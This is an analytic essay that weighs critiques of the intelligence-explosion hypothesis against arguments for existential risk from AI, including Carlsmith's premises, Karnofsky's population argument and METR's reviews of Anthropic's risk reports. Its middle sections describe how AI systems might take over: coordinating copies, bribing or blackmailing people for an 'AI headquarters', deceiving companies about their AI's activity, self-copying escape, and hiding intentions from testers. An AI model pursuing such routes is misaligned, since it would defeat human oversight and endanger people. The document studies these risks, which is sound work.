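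| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The damage in the fourth premise is roughly that of six hurricanes like Katrina. The sixth premise's probability is below 100% because the systems that took over might happen to create a good future. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases that don't fit the premises, such as dangerous systems that lack one of the three properties.

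In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the report's premises. Expecting powerful AI sooner could explain only part of the increase, because the other four premises would give only 9.9% even if the first two were certain. Carlsmith had probably also become more pessimistic about alignment or about people's ability to recover from failures. The original estimate had ranged from about 1% to 40% when he tried low and high values for every premise, and his central estimate had moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

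Carlsmith distinguishes five ideas about takeoff that people often conflate: fast progress, progress that breaks with past trends, progress that leaves one group far ahead, explosive growth from AI-driven feedback, and a single system repeatedly improving itself. He thinks all five can matter, but he assumes none of them because "serious risks can arise without them". He also says that AI could threaten humanity without being superintelligent, or even human-level in every respect. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* had already made the same claim in 2020.

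### Where superintelligence could enter unstated

Carlsmith's definition of an APS system requires only that it beat the best humans at some important tasks. This is far less demanding than superintelligence, which his opening warning about agents "much more intelligent than humans" seems to describe. He admits that the definition includes systems that might not be very threatening, even in large numbers.

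This makes it easy to exaggerate the risk by accident. A reader could think of fairly weak systems when judging whether APS systems will exist, then of overwhelmingly powerful ones when judging whether they would defeat humanity. Suppose the fifth premise has a 40% probability for very powerful systems but 5% for weaker ones, and the two cases are equally likely. Its overall probability is then 22.5%, and the total risk is 2.9% instead of 5.1%.

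Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats the singularity objection as a doubt about the first premise, namely whether anyone could build systems "powerful enough to disempower humanity" by 2070. But Carlsmith's first premise does not require systems that powerful, and on his definition much of it has already come true. For example, in autumn 2026 OpenAI's AI found a method of multiplying matrices with a lower exponent than any mathematicians had found, so it outperformed the best humans in that piece of research. Raising the probability of the first premise to 95% and leaving the others unchanged would increase the total to 7.5%. Doubts about extreme growth apply mainly to the fifth premise, which requires the systems to succeed in disempowering humanity.

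A critic can move the whole question of power into the first premise by defining the systems differently. Thorstad points to a related argument, published by the philosopher Leonard Dung in 2024, about AI that would succeed in disempowering humanity if it tried. Such a system's attempt would succeed almost by definition, so the hard part is showing that people could build one. Dung thinks they could by 2100, even without an intelligence explosion, because AI systems could gain power through their numbers or receive it from people, the two routes that Bales and colleagues describe. This version makes it harder to switch between weak and strong systems without noticing, but it does not make the conclusion more likely, because the higher probability of the last step is offset by the lower probability of the first.

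### How much depends on the fifth premise

Holding Carlsmith's other figures fixed, the total risk is 12.8% multiplied by the probability of the fifth premise.

| Probability that power-seeking disempowers humanity, given the first four premises | Total risk by 2070 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 12.8% |
| 80% | 10.3% |
| 40% (Carlsmith's figure) | 5.1% |
| 20% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 0.1% |

In a short defense of the 40%, Carlsmith writes that a trillion dollars of damage is very different from the loss of all human control and might not lead to it, "especially in slower take-off scenarios". Elsewhere he says that a key way efforts to correct the systems could fail is that AI progresses very rapidly, perhaps because it has automated AI research. The possibility of an intelligence explosion therefore contributes to his estimate, though he does not assume that one will happen.

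Carlsmith does not say how much the possibility of an intelligence explosion contributes to his 40% estimate for the fifth premise. Suppose that misaligned systems would disempower humanity in 80% of cases after an explosion. If an explosion has a 10% chance of happening once the first four premises are true, it accounts for 8 of the 40 percentage points. Someone who then ruled out an explosion should lower the fifth premise to about 36% and the overall estimate to 4.6%. If the chance of an explosion is 40%, it accounts for 32 of the 40 points, and ruling it out lowers the overall estimate to 1.7%. Two people who accept all of Carlsmith's numbers could therefore disagree this much about how far Thorstad's critique should lower them.

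Takeoff speed affects the fourth premise too. Carlsmith gives it only 65%, partly because he expects "warning shots", in which weaker systems are caught lying, escaping from test environments or taking resources, and people respond before anything worse happens. A longer takeoff gives people more time to respond.

### Thorstad's three hurdles

Thorstad names three hurdles for arguments that, like Carlsmith's, do without the singularity hypothesis.

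Without an intelligence explosion, one difficulty is explaining how AI systems would gain control if rivals have time to compete and people have time to react. Thorstad frames this as the difficulty of forming a singleton, a single agent that controls the world. Carlsmith answers that no singleton is necessary. Humans as a group decide what happens to chimpanzees, even though no single person or institution rules the world. People could similarly lose control to many AI systems that compete with one another. Carlsmith thinks the human position would be "tenuous" if basically all the most capable systems sought power in unintended ways and drove most scientific and economic growth.

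That is a good answer about the singleton, but it makes the demanding assumption that nearly all of the leading systems are misaligned at once. This could happen if companies used similar training methods that shared a flaw. Time would help people look for the flaw, and they could use trustworthy AI systems to guard against the others. Carlsmith accepts this, and notes that people have sometimes held back from a technology, as with human cloning. He also gives reasons why time might not be enough. Penalising a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that its developers would detect. More capable systems may make fewer visible mistakes, so that the problem seems to be going away. And a company that accepts a slower or weaker product for the sake of safety may lose business to one that doesn't. A slow takeoff therefore makes the fifth premise less likely, but how much less depends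 on how well companies and governments would use the time.

Thorstad next questions whether AI systems would have enough power to cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith replaces Bostrom's cognitive superpowers with more ordinary abilities, such as hacking, making money, influencing people and obtaining weapons. Thorstad objects that these might allow AI systems to cause a financial crisis or misfire some missiles, but that these harms would be vastly smaller. He cites Ord's view that even using every existing nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

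The comparison with nuclear weapons supports Thorstad less than it seems to. Survivors of a nuclear war could start to rebuild unopposed, whereas Carlsmith's basic worry is about opponents that keep working against recovery. AI systems could keep backup copies, would not need food or breathable air, and might have no known location to threaten with retaliation. They also would not have to kill everyone. Carlsmith suggests that they could gain power mainly by peaceful means, selling valuable goods and services until people depended on them.

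Even so, Thorstad is right that this part of Carlsmith's case is thin. Carlsmith offers his list of abilities as illustrations, and says it also shows how many constraints a power-seeking system would face. He notes that a system can be better than the best individual worker without being better than the best human organisations with the best technology, including AI systems on their side. The report does not show that a realistic combination of these abilities would be enough, so the 40% is mostly a judgement. A reader can understand the argument and still reject that figure as much too high.

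The last difficulty is explaining why anyone should act now. If the danger is far off, safety methods designed for today's AI may be useless for later systems, just as methods designed for older, rule-based "expert systems" would help little with neural networks. Future generations will also know more and have more money to spend on the problem.

Carlsmith leaves aside what people should do, so his report contains no direct reply to Thorstad's point. But a 5% risk by 2070 is the same size whether or not work done today would reduce it. Thorstad's point also confuses when AI will reach roughly human level with how fast it would improve afterward. Doubts about an intelligence explosion concern thek second question, and AI could reach that level soon and then improve slowly. Problems that develop slowly can also need early work. Carlsmith, like Garfinkel, gives the example of climate change,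 which was still getting worse more than a century after scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect.

### An objection unrelated to growth

In a 2026 paper, Thorstad raises a different objection to Carlsmith's argument, challenging its use of instrumental convergence to support the third and fourth premises. The objection would apply equally if an intelligence explosion were certain. Thorstad separates three claims that people tend to treat as one: that power would help AI systems achieve their goals, that they would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Power could likewise be useful to an AI system whose other aims rule out taking it by force.

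Misalignment alone does not close this gap. A system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. Thorstad accepts that training often produces unintended goals, as in the boat-racing game, but replies that many of these examples come from very simple systems, while language models understand instructions much better. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

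The conversation is good evidence that advanced AI would not follow its instructions in absurdly literal ways, but weak evidence about what a system with real power would do. Carlsmith expects a sophisticated system to know what its testers want to hear, whatever its goals are, so a system that planned to seize power might give the same answer as one that never would.

Thorstad also discusses a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which some people have taken as mathematical support for the danger. It shows, roughly, that for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does best by keeping its options open. For example, an agent might be able to either accept being switched off or enter a room and settle in one of two states there. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to these three outcomes. A patient agent heads for the largest reward, which is in the room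 in four of the six cases, so "most" reward assignments lead it to avoid being switched off.

Thorstad objects that the result depends on how one counts states. Suppose the designers replace the "off" state with ten harmless states in which the agent counts sheep for ever. One of these ten now has the largest of the twelve rewards five times out of six, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to count sheep. Either this inference is sound and the danger is easy to fix, or it is unsound and so is the original one. Training also does not pick goals at random from all possible goals, a point similar to Garfinkel's about aeroplane windows. This is a strong objection to treating the theorem as a forecast of what AI will do, though Carlsmith's argument does not depend on the theorem.

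The objection to instrumental convergence is less decisive against the premises as Carlsmith words them. Thorstad says the argument needs a wide range of intelligent agents to seek power to a catastrophic degree. But the fourth premise requires only that some systems do serious damage, and the fifth allows for the combined effect of their power-seeking. A thousand systems that each sought somewhat more money and influence than they should have might together disempower people, even if none sought to rule the world. However, if few systems sought much power, the rest could help people stop them, so Thorstad's doubts are still a reason to assign lower probabilities to the third and fourth premises.

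Thorstad treats the two criticisms separately, describing power-seeking and the singularity hypothesis as the two leading arguments for existential risk from AI and offering one paper against each. Carlsmith's figures show why a critic might want both. If doubts about growth halve the fifth premise, the total falls from 5.1% to 2.6%. If doubts about power-seeking halve each of the third and fourth, it falls to 1.3%. With both, it falls to about 0.6%. The singularity objection could lower the total much more on its own only if someone thought that misaligned AI had almost no chance of disempowering humanity without an explosion.

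### Plateaus and longer periods

Slow growth offers even less protection over a longer period. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) reduce the argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Their time frame is a few thousand years. They count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction, but not a world in which AI governs and leaves people free in their personal lives. Carlsmith would probably count that world as disempowerment, so the two arguments concern slightly different risks.

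Cappelen and colleagues then describe four ways in which humanity might survive. In a "technical plateau", the science proves too hard and AI never becomes dangerous enough to destroy humanity. In a "cultural plateau", people ban the research. In the other two, powerful AI arrives, but either its goals do not lead it to destroy humanity or people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Humanity is destroyed only if all four protections fail, so the risk is the product of their probabilities of failure, each conditional on the earlier protections having failed.

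The singularity critique bears most directly on the technical plateau. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that a plateau will save us: recursive self-improvement could produce superintelligence, millions of roughly human-level systems could be dangerous without it, and progress from larger models suggests that such systems are coming. Only the first reason involves an intelligence explosion. Someone who rejects that reason might raise the probability of a plateau from 10% to 20%, which would cut the total risk by one ninth. To halve the risk, they would have to raise the probability to 55%.

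Thorstad's evidence does not obviously justify a change that large. If good ideas become harder to find, AI may take a century to make the progress Bostrom expected in a year, but a century is short on this scale. A plateau requires a limit that AI never gets past, and Thorstad gives no evidence that physical limits lie below the level at which AI becomes dangerous.

The case against relying on oversight also depends heavily on the long time frame. Cappelen and colleagues argue that every safeguard has some chance of failing and that small risks add up. If dangerous AI systems existed and had a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, independently of other years, the risk would be about 5% over fifty years and 63% over a thousand. This result requires no further growth in capability, but it does require the risk to stay that high. At one in 100,000 a year, the total over a thousand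 years would be only 1%. Cappelen and colleagues expect new capabilities to keep bringing new dangers before safety methods catch up, so they do rely on continued progress, though not on a fast takeoff.

Svarc, who criticizes Cappelen and colleagues in *Defending Alignment*, also compares AI systems to states. Svarc argues that anyone who predicts destruction should describe how conflict would lead to it, because conflicting goals alone are not enough. Cappelen and colleagues reply that states may well cause such a catastrophe over thousands of years, and that humanity might be unable to deter AI systems "vastly more powerful than humans". The second reply requires a very large gap in power, but the gap need not open quickly. If AI systems were only somewhat more capable than people, threats and bargains might restrain them much as they restrain states.

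## How capable AI must be to cause an existential catastrophe

The more powerful AI must be, relative to people, to cause an existential catastrophe, the more growth in AI capabilities an argument for risk has to assume. Doubts about an intelligence explosion remove most of the estimated risk if AI must become a thousand times as intelligent as people before it could defeat them, but very little if a great many systems no cleverer than a good engineer would be enough.

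### Orders of magnitude beyond people

Advocates of the singularity hypothesis set the most demanding requirement. In their pessimistic scenarios, as Thorstad describes them, AI becomes powerful enough to make humanity "extinct, impotent or irrelevant at will". Thorstad says this would take the level of intelligence the advocates envision, which is usually several orders of magnitude beyond the average human.

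That answer gives a level of capability that would probably be sufficient, but a lower level might also be enough, because an existential catastrophe does not require AI that can win "at will". AI systems with a 30% chance of winning a conflict with humanity would not meet that standard, but they would be extremely dangerous. Human conquerors have seldom had much advantage in intelligence, if any. The Spaniards who overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires were no cleverer than the people they defeated, but they had steel weapons, horses, local allies and smallpox, which they spread unintentionally. Defeating one empire is much easier than disempowering everyone on Earth, so the example shows only that factors other than intelligence also help decide such conflicts.

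Diminishing returns and bottlenecks matter most if only vastly superhuman machines could disempower humanity. A forecaster who thinks so should lower their estimate of existential risk almost in proportion to any fall in the probability of reaching such machines. The end date of the forecast also matters, because AI progress that keeps slowing down could still produce large gains in capability before 2100.

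### Rapid progress that stops well short of that

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's weak singularity hypothesis predicts rapid AI progress but does not require machines to become vastly more intelligent than people. This makes it easier to defend than a stronger version that does, but they need a separate argument for their claim that it is nearly as worrying for AI safety.

The abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, describes the most extreme takeoffs as highly improbable, but describes as credible the idea that recursive self-improvement could soon bring "safety-relevant changes" in what AI can do. Such a change could fall far short of threatening human survival. For example, a model could become good enough at hacking to need new safeguards.

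In the interview with Haimes, Thorstad criticizes the weak version as backpedalling by people who now predict only that AI will grow until it reaches roughly human level, with no acceleration. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson make a considerably stronger claim, because they predict rapid progress.

The best reason to worry about the weak version is that it would leave less time to prepare. Suppose that AI makes capability research ten times faster and safety research five times faster. Safety researchers would then complete half as much work before each new level of capability as they do today. Legislators and regulators would have a tenth of the time if they worked at their present pace. Even a two-year burst of progress would cause these losses, so they do not depend on how far progress eventually goes.

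How far progress goes affects whether people could recover from a mistake. Suppose that rapid progress leads to a serious loss of control half the time under either version. If the strong version is true and the systems are orders of magnitude more capable than people, the loss might be permanent in 90% of those cases, which makes the overall risk 45%. If only the weak version is true and the systems are moderately superhuman, people might regain control more often. The loss might then be permanent in 30% of those cases, which makes the overall risk 15%.

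The weak version can still contribute more to a forecaster's total. If the strong version has a probability of 5%, and the weak version without the strong one 40%, they contribute 2.25 and 6 percentage points. If the forecaster then became certain that growth would level off early, and moved the 5% to the weak version, the combined risk would fall only from 8.25% to 6.75%. But if moderately superhuman systems could keep control in 5% of cases instead of 30%, the weak version's original contribution would be 1 percentage point instead of 6. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's argument therefore supports an estimate as high as Ord's 10% only when combined with a further argument that such systems could defeat humanity.

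The usual objections to an intelligence explosion apply much less to the weak version, which needs neither an r above 1 nor an unlimited speed-up. The objection that could defeat it is the pessimistic estimate that extra AI researchers would achieve almost nothing without more computers for experiments.

Some evidence suggests that AI is starting to contribute substantially to AI research. In autumn 2026 METR used extensive non-public data from Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Both can be true, since AI can speed up research well before it could cause a catastrophe. These findings support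 the weak hypothesis's first claim, that AI will help with AI research, more than its second, that rapid progress will follow.

### Human-level AI in very large numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity. The argument relies mostly on the number of such systems. Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that AI systems kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and thinks superintelligent systems could do this too.

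The argument starts from the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky imagines a system that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Using figures adapted from a report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumes that training it takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run the system for:

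10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 320 million years

It could therefore run about 320 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky compares this number with the world's working-age population, which is about 5 billion, and with the US armed forces, which have fewer than one person for every 100 copies. If the copies worked at human speed without stopping, they would work as many hours as about 1.4 billion full-time employees.

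The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. If training took a year, the same computers could run 320 million copies. If it took three months, the developer would have needed four times as many computers, which could run about 1.3 billion copies.

These totals are only as reliable as the assumptions about how much computing power the AI needs for running and training. The figure for running each copy is about a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report. The figure for training is about ten times what the report expected to be available in 2036, the year of the example. Karnofsky says that a later date would only make the population larger. By the same reasoning, human-level AI that arrived sooner and needed less computing power for training would start with fewer copies.

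| Operations used in training | Copies for a year at 10^14 operations a second | Copies for a year at 10^15 operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 320 million | 32 million |
| 10^29 | 32 million | 3.2 million |
| 10^28 | 3.2 million | 320,000 |

A workforce of 320,000 is about the size of a very large company's, and we wouldn't expect such a company to conquer the world. The AI's developer would need roughly ten doublings to reach 320 million copies. Karnofsky expects the systems to earn money that could pay for more computers, and to find ways of running more copies on each one. The second process is the feedback loop that economists measure with r. The argument therefore depends on research returns in the bottom row, but not in the top row, where the population is already enormous on the first day. With the values used earlier, ten doublings of software quality would take about six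 years if r is 1.2 and 20 years if it is 0.8. Poor returns would delay the large population, and buying more computers would shorten the delay.

Thorstad's main objections do little to weaken this part of the argument, because they concern growth in AI capabilities beyond human level. Karnofsky's argument requires human-level systems, enough computers to run them and people who want to use them. The last condition is easy to meet, because hundreds of millions of skilled workers who need no salary would be extremely valuable. Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of increasing the number of AI systems, because it is profitable.

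### Cooperation and access to the physical world

Karnofsky assumes that the AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity. He makes this simplification deliberately, to separate whether they could win from whether they would try. His argument therefore gives no overall estimate of risk, but it can support a high probability for Carlsmith's fifth premise, that power-seeking by AI systems would go on to disempower humanity.

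Karnofsky also relies on this assumption to dismiss the hope that rival AI systems would keep each other in check. If all of them side against people, the relevant comparison is between AI's total resources and humanity's, and it does not matter which company runs which system. But if half of the systems remained loyal, people would have an AI workforce as large as the one opposing them, along with the factories, the armies and the legal right to switch computers off. A small number of disloyal systems would probably lose.

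Copies of one AI system with the same training probably have the same aims, so they may cooperate more easily than human conspirators, with less to negotiate about. But their uniformity, which might make a million copies poor researchers, could also make them easier to stop, because they have the same weaknesses. A test that exposed one copy's disloyalty might expose all of them, and a flaw that let people disable one copy might let people disable the rest.

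The systems' other main difficulty is that they run on computers that people can unplug. Karnofsky accepts that if the systems' intentions became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. The systems would therefore need somewhere safe to operate, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". They might persuade, pay or blackmail people to rent property and servers for them. They might exploit security flaws to make a company believe that its AI systems were doing their normal work. If armies already relied on AI to operate drones and other weapons, the systems could defend territory or make a deal with a government.

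Each of these steps is possible, and criminals and hostile states already do some of them. The whole sequence is more doubtful, because it requires a very large operation to stay hidden, or at least ambiguous, until it is too strong to attack. Karnofsky expects AI systems to misbehave occasionally, but thinks these incidents would not make the world stop using AI. Karnofsky compares the situation to a revolution, in which most people avoid hopeless uprisings and then join in suddenly when they see a real chance of success. But many revolutions fail, and governments often detect conspiracies because one member talks.

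Karnofsky also considers a world in which people are cautious and run very few human-level systems. The danger there would come from a single system that escaped, hacked into or rented computers, and copied itself. It would have little competition for computing power. But it would have to build up its numbers from almost nothing while people were already being careful, so this scenario depends much more on fast growth and poor computer security.

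Hundreds of millions of AI scientists could think of new weapons quickly, but they would still have to test and manufacture them. Building robots takes factories, metals and electricity, and making a biological weapon takes laboratory work. Thorstad observes that one slow step can hold back a whole process, which applies to military production at least as well as to AI research. These bottlenecks make a sudden victory by human-level systems unlikely unless people have already put those systems in charge of a great deal of machinery. They are less of an obstacle to systems that can wait for years while people install them in factories and armies.

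### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Thorstad argues that even using every nuclear weapon would probably not cause an existential catastrophe. The same argument applies to several items on Karnofsky's list. For example, hacking most of the world's computers would do tremendous damage, but probably less than thousands of nuclear explosions.

Karnofsky largely agrees with Thorstad about how much damage civilisation can take. The post describes civilisation as "pretty robust" because it came through two world wars and enormous changes in technology without seeming to come close to collapse. Karnofsky says that if mass unemployment or propaganda were the worst things AI could cause, helping people in poor countries would probably still be a better use of time. Karnofsky worries about an opponent that can plan, invent and recruit as people do, and that outnumbers them. As in Carlsmith's case,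 the comparison with past events provides little evidence about an opponent that could keep people from recovering.

The comparison does expose a problem with Karnofsky's argument, which is that AI systems depend on power stations, chip factories and repair crews, all currently run by people. An attack as destructive as a nuclear war would probably shut down the attackers' own computers within weeks. Human-level systems would therefore have good reason to avoid mass destruction until robots could maintain everything they needed. That could take decades, and until then people could in effect stop the systems by refusing to run what they depend on. Routes that leave the economy intact, such as bribery, blackmail and the capture of governments, avoid this problem, but they require many people to cooperate for a long time.

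A takeover by human-level AI is therefore conceivable, but it would not be easy. A large population of cooperating systems could plausibly win if it already controlled factories and weapons, but would face a much harder task if it were confined to data centres. These cases differ in how much control people have given the systems, which has little to do with how intelligent the systems are.

### Capability and power

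*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, centres on the difference between an AI system's capability (what it is able to do) and its power (its ability to change the world around it). An AI system might be able to run an electricity grid better than any engineer, but it has no power over the grid until somebody connects it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep limiting the power of AI even as its capability increases. They also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes would have serious consequences.

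If this objection is correct, progress in the laboratory is a poor guide to risk, whether or not it comes from self-improvement. The objection therefore applies even in cases where doubts about growth do not. It is strongest against arguments about human-level AI, which would have to get most of its power from people, and weaker against a vastly superhuman system, which might find ways to take power that nobody had thought to guard against.

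A common reply is that cautious organisations do not decide how quickly everybody else adopts AI. In July 2025, after an update, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and produced violent abuse. The company briefly withdrew it and then restored it, and millions of people continued to ask it factual questions. The episode does not refute the prediction about high-stakes uses, because a chatbot on a social network has lower stakes than a power grid. But an AI system looking for computers, money and human allies would not need access to a power grid at first, and could begin with the least careful companies.

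Evidence about current systems suggests that their limited capability does more than safeguards to keep the risk of catastrophe low. Anthropic had concluded that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

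Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though the reviewers say the company made no redactions and they did not change their conclusions. The review also covers only one developer's models at one date. Still, if good evidence of effective safeguards existed, one would expect to find it in a company's own safety case.

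If limited capability is the main protection, any further progress weakens it, including slow progress that people make without help from AI. An intelligence explosion would remove the protection sooner. Nobody can say with much confidence what level of capability would end it, partly because researchers have no agreed way to test for that level. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to seize control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Cotra thinks it is hard to set a confident upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

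### Catastrophe without a takeover

In some arguments, AI causes an existential catastrophe without defeating anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future through steady improvements in AI, without a sudden jump in capability or a coordinated attempt to seize power. It argues that economies and governments serve human interests reasonably well partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Labour has received around 60% of US national income for more than a century. If AI did the work instead, companies and states could prosper without most people and would have less reason to serve their interests.

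People might not feel poorer while this happened. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share of income going to people falls from 100% to 20%. They would have twice as much to spend, but only a fifth of the influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people would also struggle to afford land, energy and food, because AI-run businesses could outbid them.

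The argument depends on AI being able to do almost every kind of work more cheaply than people. This is a high level of capability, well above that of a narrow tool, though no system has to be a genius. Diminishing returns matter to the argument only if they stop AI before it becomes that broad and cheap. Slow progress might even make the change harder to resist, since no single step would look like an emergency.

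It is less clear that the loss would be permanent. People who still had the vote or made up the army could take back control, and Kulveit and colleagues note that past regimes eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. For the loss to be irreversible, AI would also have to do the work of soldiers and police well enough to defeat a revolt. The later stages of this scenario therefore require AI-run institutions to be stronger than the people they govern, but that strength would come from the positions people gave them, not from an intelligence explosion.

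In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios describe only the feedback that makes matters worse. Historically, people have organised against technologies that threatened them, and the expectation of powerful AI could itself cause serious conflict long before it arrived. Local opposition to data centres in the United States is a mild example. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, making resistance harder to organise. That pressure is real, but they do not show that it would overcome resistance everywhere and permanently. Jedlička's objection is a strong reason to give this scenario a much lower probability than its economic premises alone would suggest.

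The argument that requires the least capable AI is the accumulative hypothesis in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024). Under this hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption, gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. AI systems already cause some of these harms, so diminishing returns and bottlenecks offer little protection.

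But the comparison with nuclear weapons weakens the case for this scenario the most. The collapse would have to be harder to recover from than a nuclear war, yet unlike in Karnofsky's scenario, no opponent would keep people from rebuilding. Kasirzadeh gives good reasons to think that separate harms can reinforce one another, and they could well lead to a disaster, but showing that the survivors would never recover requires a much stronger argument.

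## Capability growth from scaling rather than self-improvement

A vast workforce of human-level AI systems could be dangerous even if AI had played no part in creating it. Developers might build such systems by training larger models with more data and computing power, using better methods that human researchers find. A risk estimate based on this route assumes that these inputs will keep increasing, and keep making AI more capable, until it can cause an existential catastrophe, but the estimate does not require a feedback loop in which AI improves AI.

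### From brains to measured trends

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI, or transformative AI, would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train such a system, and when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it.

Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, so Cotra estimated it from biology. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, it performs 10^24 in a billion seconds of life, or about 32 years. A similar estimate for all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history comes to about 10^41. Cotra assigned probabilities to these figures and several in between, then projected how quickly computing would get cheaper, methods more efficient and budgets larger. The median date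 for transformative AI was about 2050, which Cotra revised to about 2040 two years later.

These projections continued past trends and did not depend on AI speeding up AI research. Their main weakness was the starting point, since the lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of 10^17 and a brain may be a poor guide to what a very different system needs. They also forecast only dates, so anyone who accepted them still needed other reasons to think the resulting AI would be misaligned and seek power.

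Forecasters can now extrapolate from the observed performance of AI systems. METR defines an AI agent's "time horizon" as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed people on a range of tasks and estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's model o3. The horizon of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

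In January 2026 the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours, and Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above the long-run trend. METR soon estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already felt much too conservative. METR's estimate was very uncertain, however, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. An increase from 110 minutes to 12 hours in about ten months implies a doubling time of less than four months, but at the interval's lower bound the doubling time would be six and a half months, which is close to the old trend.

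### Scaling laws

Scaling laws are regular relationships between a model's performance and the resources that go into training it. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that loss falls as a power of computing power:

L = (C₀ / C)^α

L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, C₀ is a constant, and α is about 0.05. Ten times as much computing power therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. The table starts from a loss of 3. Its last column gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigns to the actual next piece of text.

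| Computing power | Loss | Probability of the correct next piece |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 5% |
| 10 | 2.67 | 7% |
| 100 | 2.38 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 22% |

Halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power. Later versions of the formula add a minimum loss, because no model could predict every word that people write. Thorstad correctly observes that a power law falls short of hyperbolic growth and, on the leading estimates, even of the proportional gains that Chalmers's argument requires. Scaling laws by themselves therefore do not support the singularity hypothesis.

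Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same methods, so most of the difference between them comes from compute. Time horizon, the length of tasks a model can do, rose roughly as a power of compute over about four orders of magnitude. If that pattern holds generally, exponential growth in compute brings exponential growth in time horizon, even while loss falls slowly. The evidence is thin, since it covers only two families and relies mostly on time horizons inferred from other benchmarks. It also shows some levelling off among the largest models.

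Thorstad accepts that abilities sometimes emerge abruptly as models grow, but thinks this adds little to the case for a singularity. For an argument based on scaling, abrupt changes matter mainly because they would give people less warning.

### Exponential inputs and linear gains

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows less than proportionally with computing power. He cites *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which studied five fields and found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear improvements.

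| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power |
|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points |
| Go | 246 Elo points |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale |
| Weather prediction | One third of a degree in three-day forecasts |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points in drilling success |

If intelligence behaves like these measures, it grows only linearly while computing power grows exponentially. For intelligence to grow exponentially, computing power would have to grow faster than exponentially. This is a serious problem for inferring an intelligence explosion from the growth of computing.

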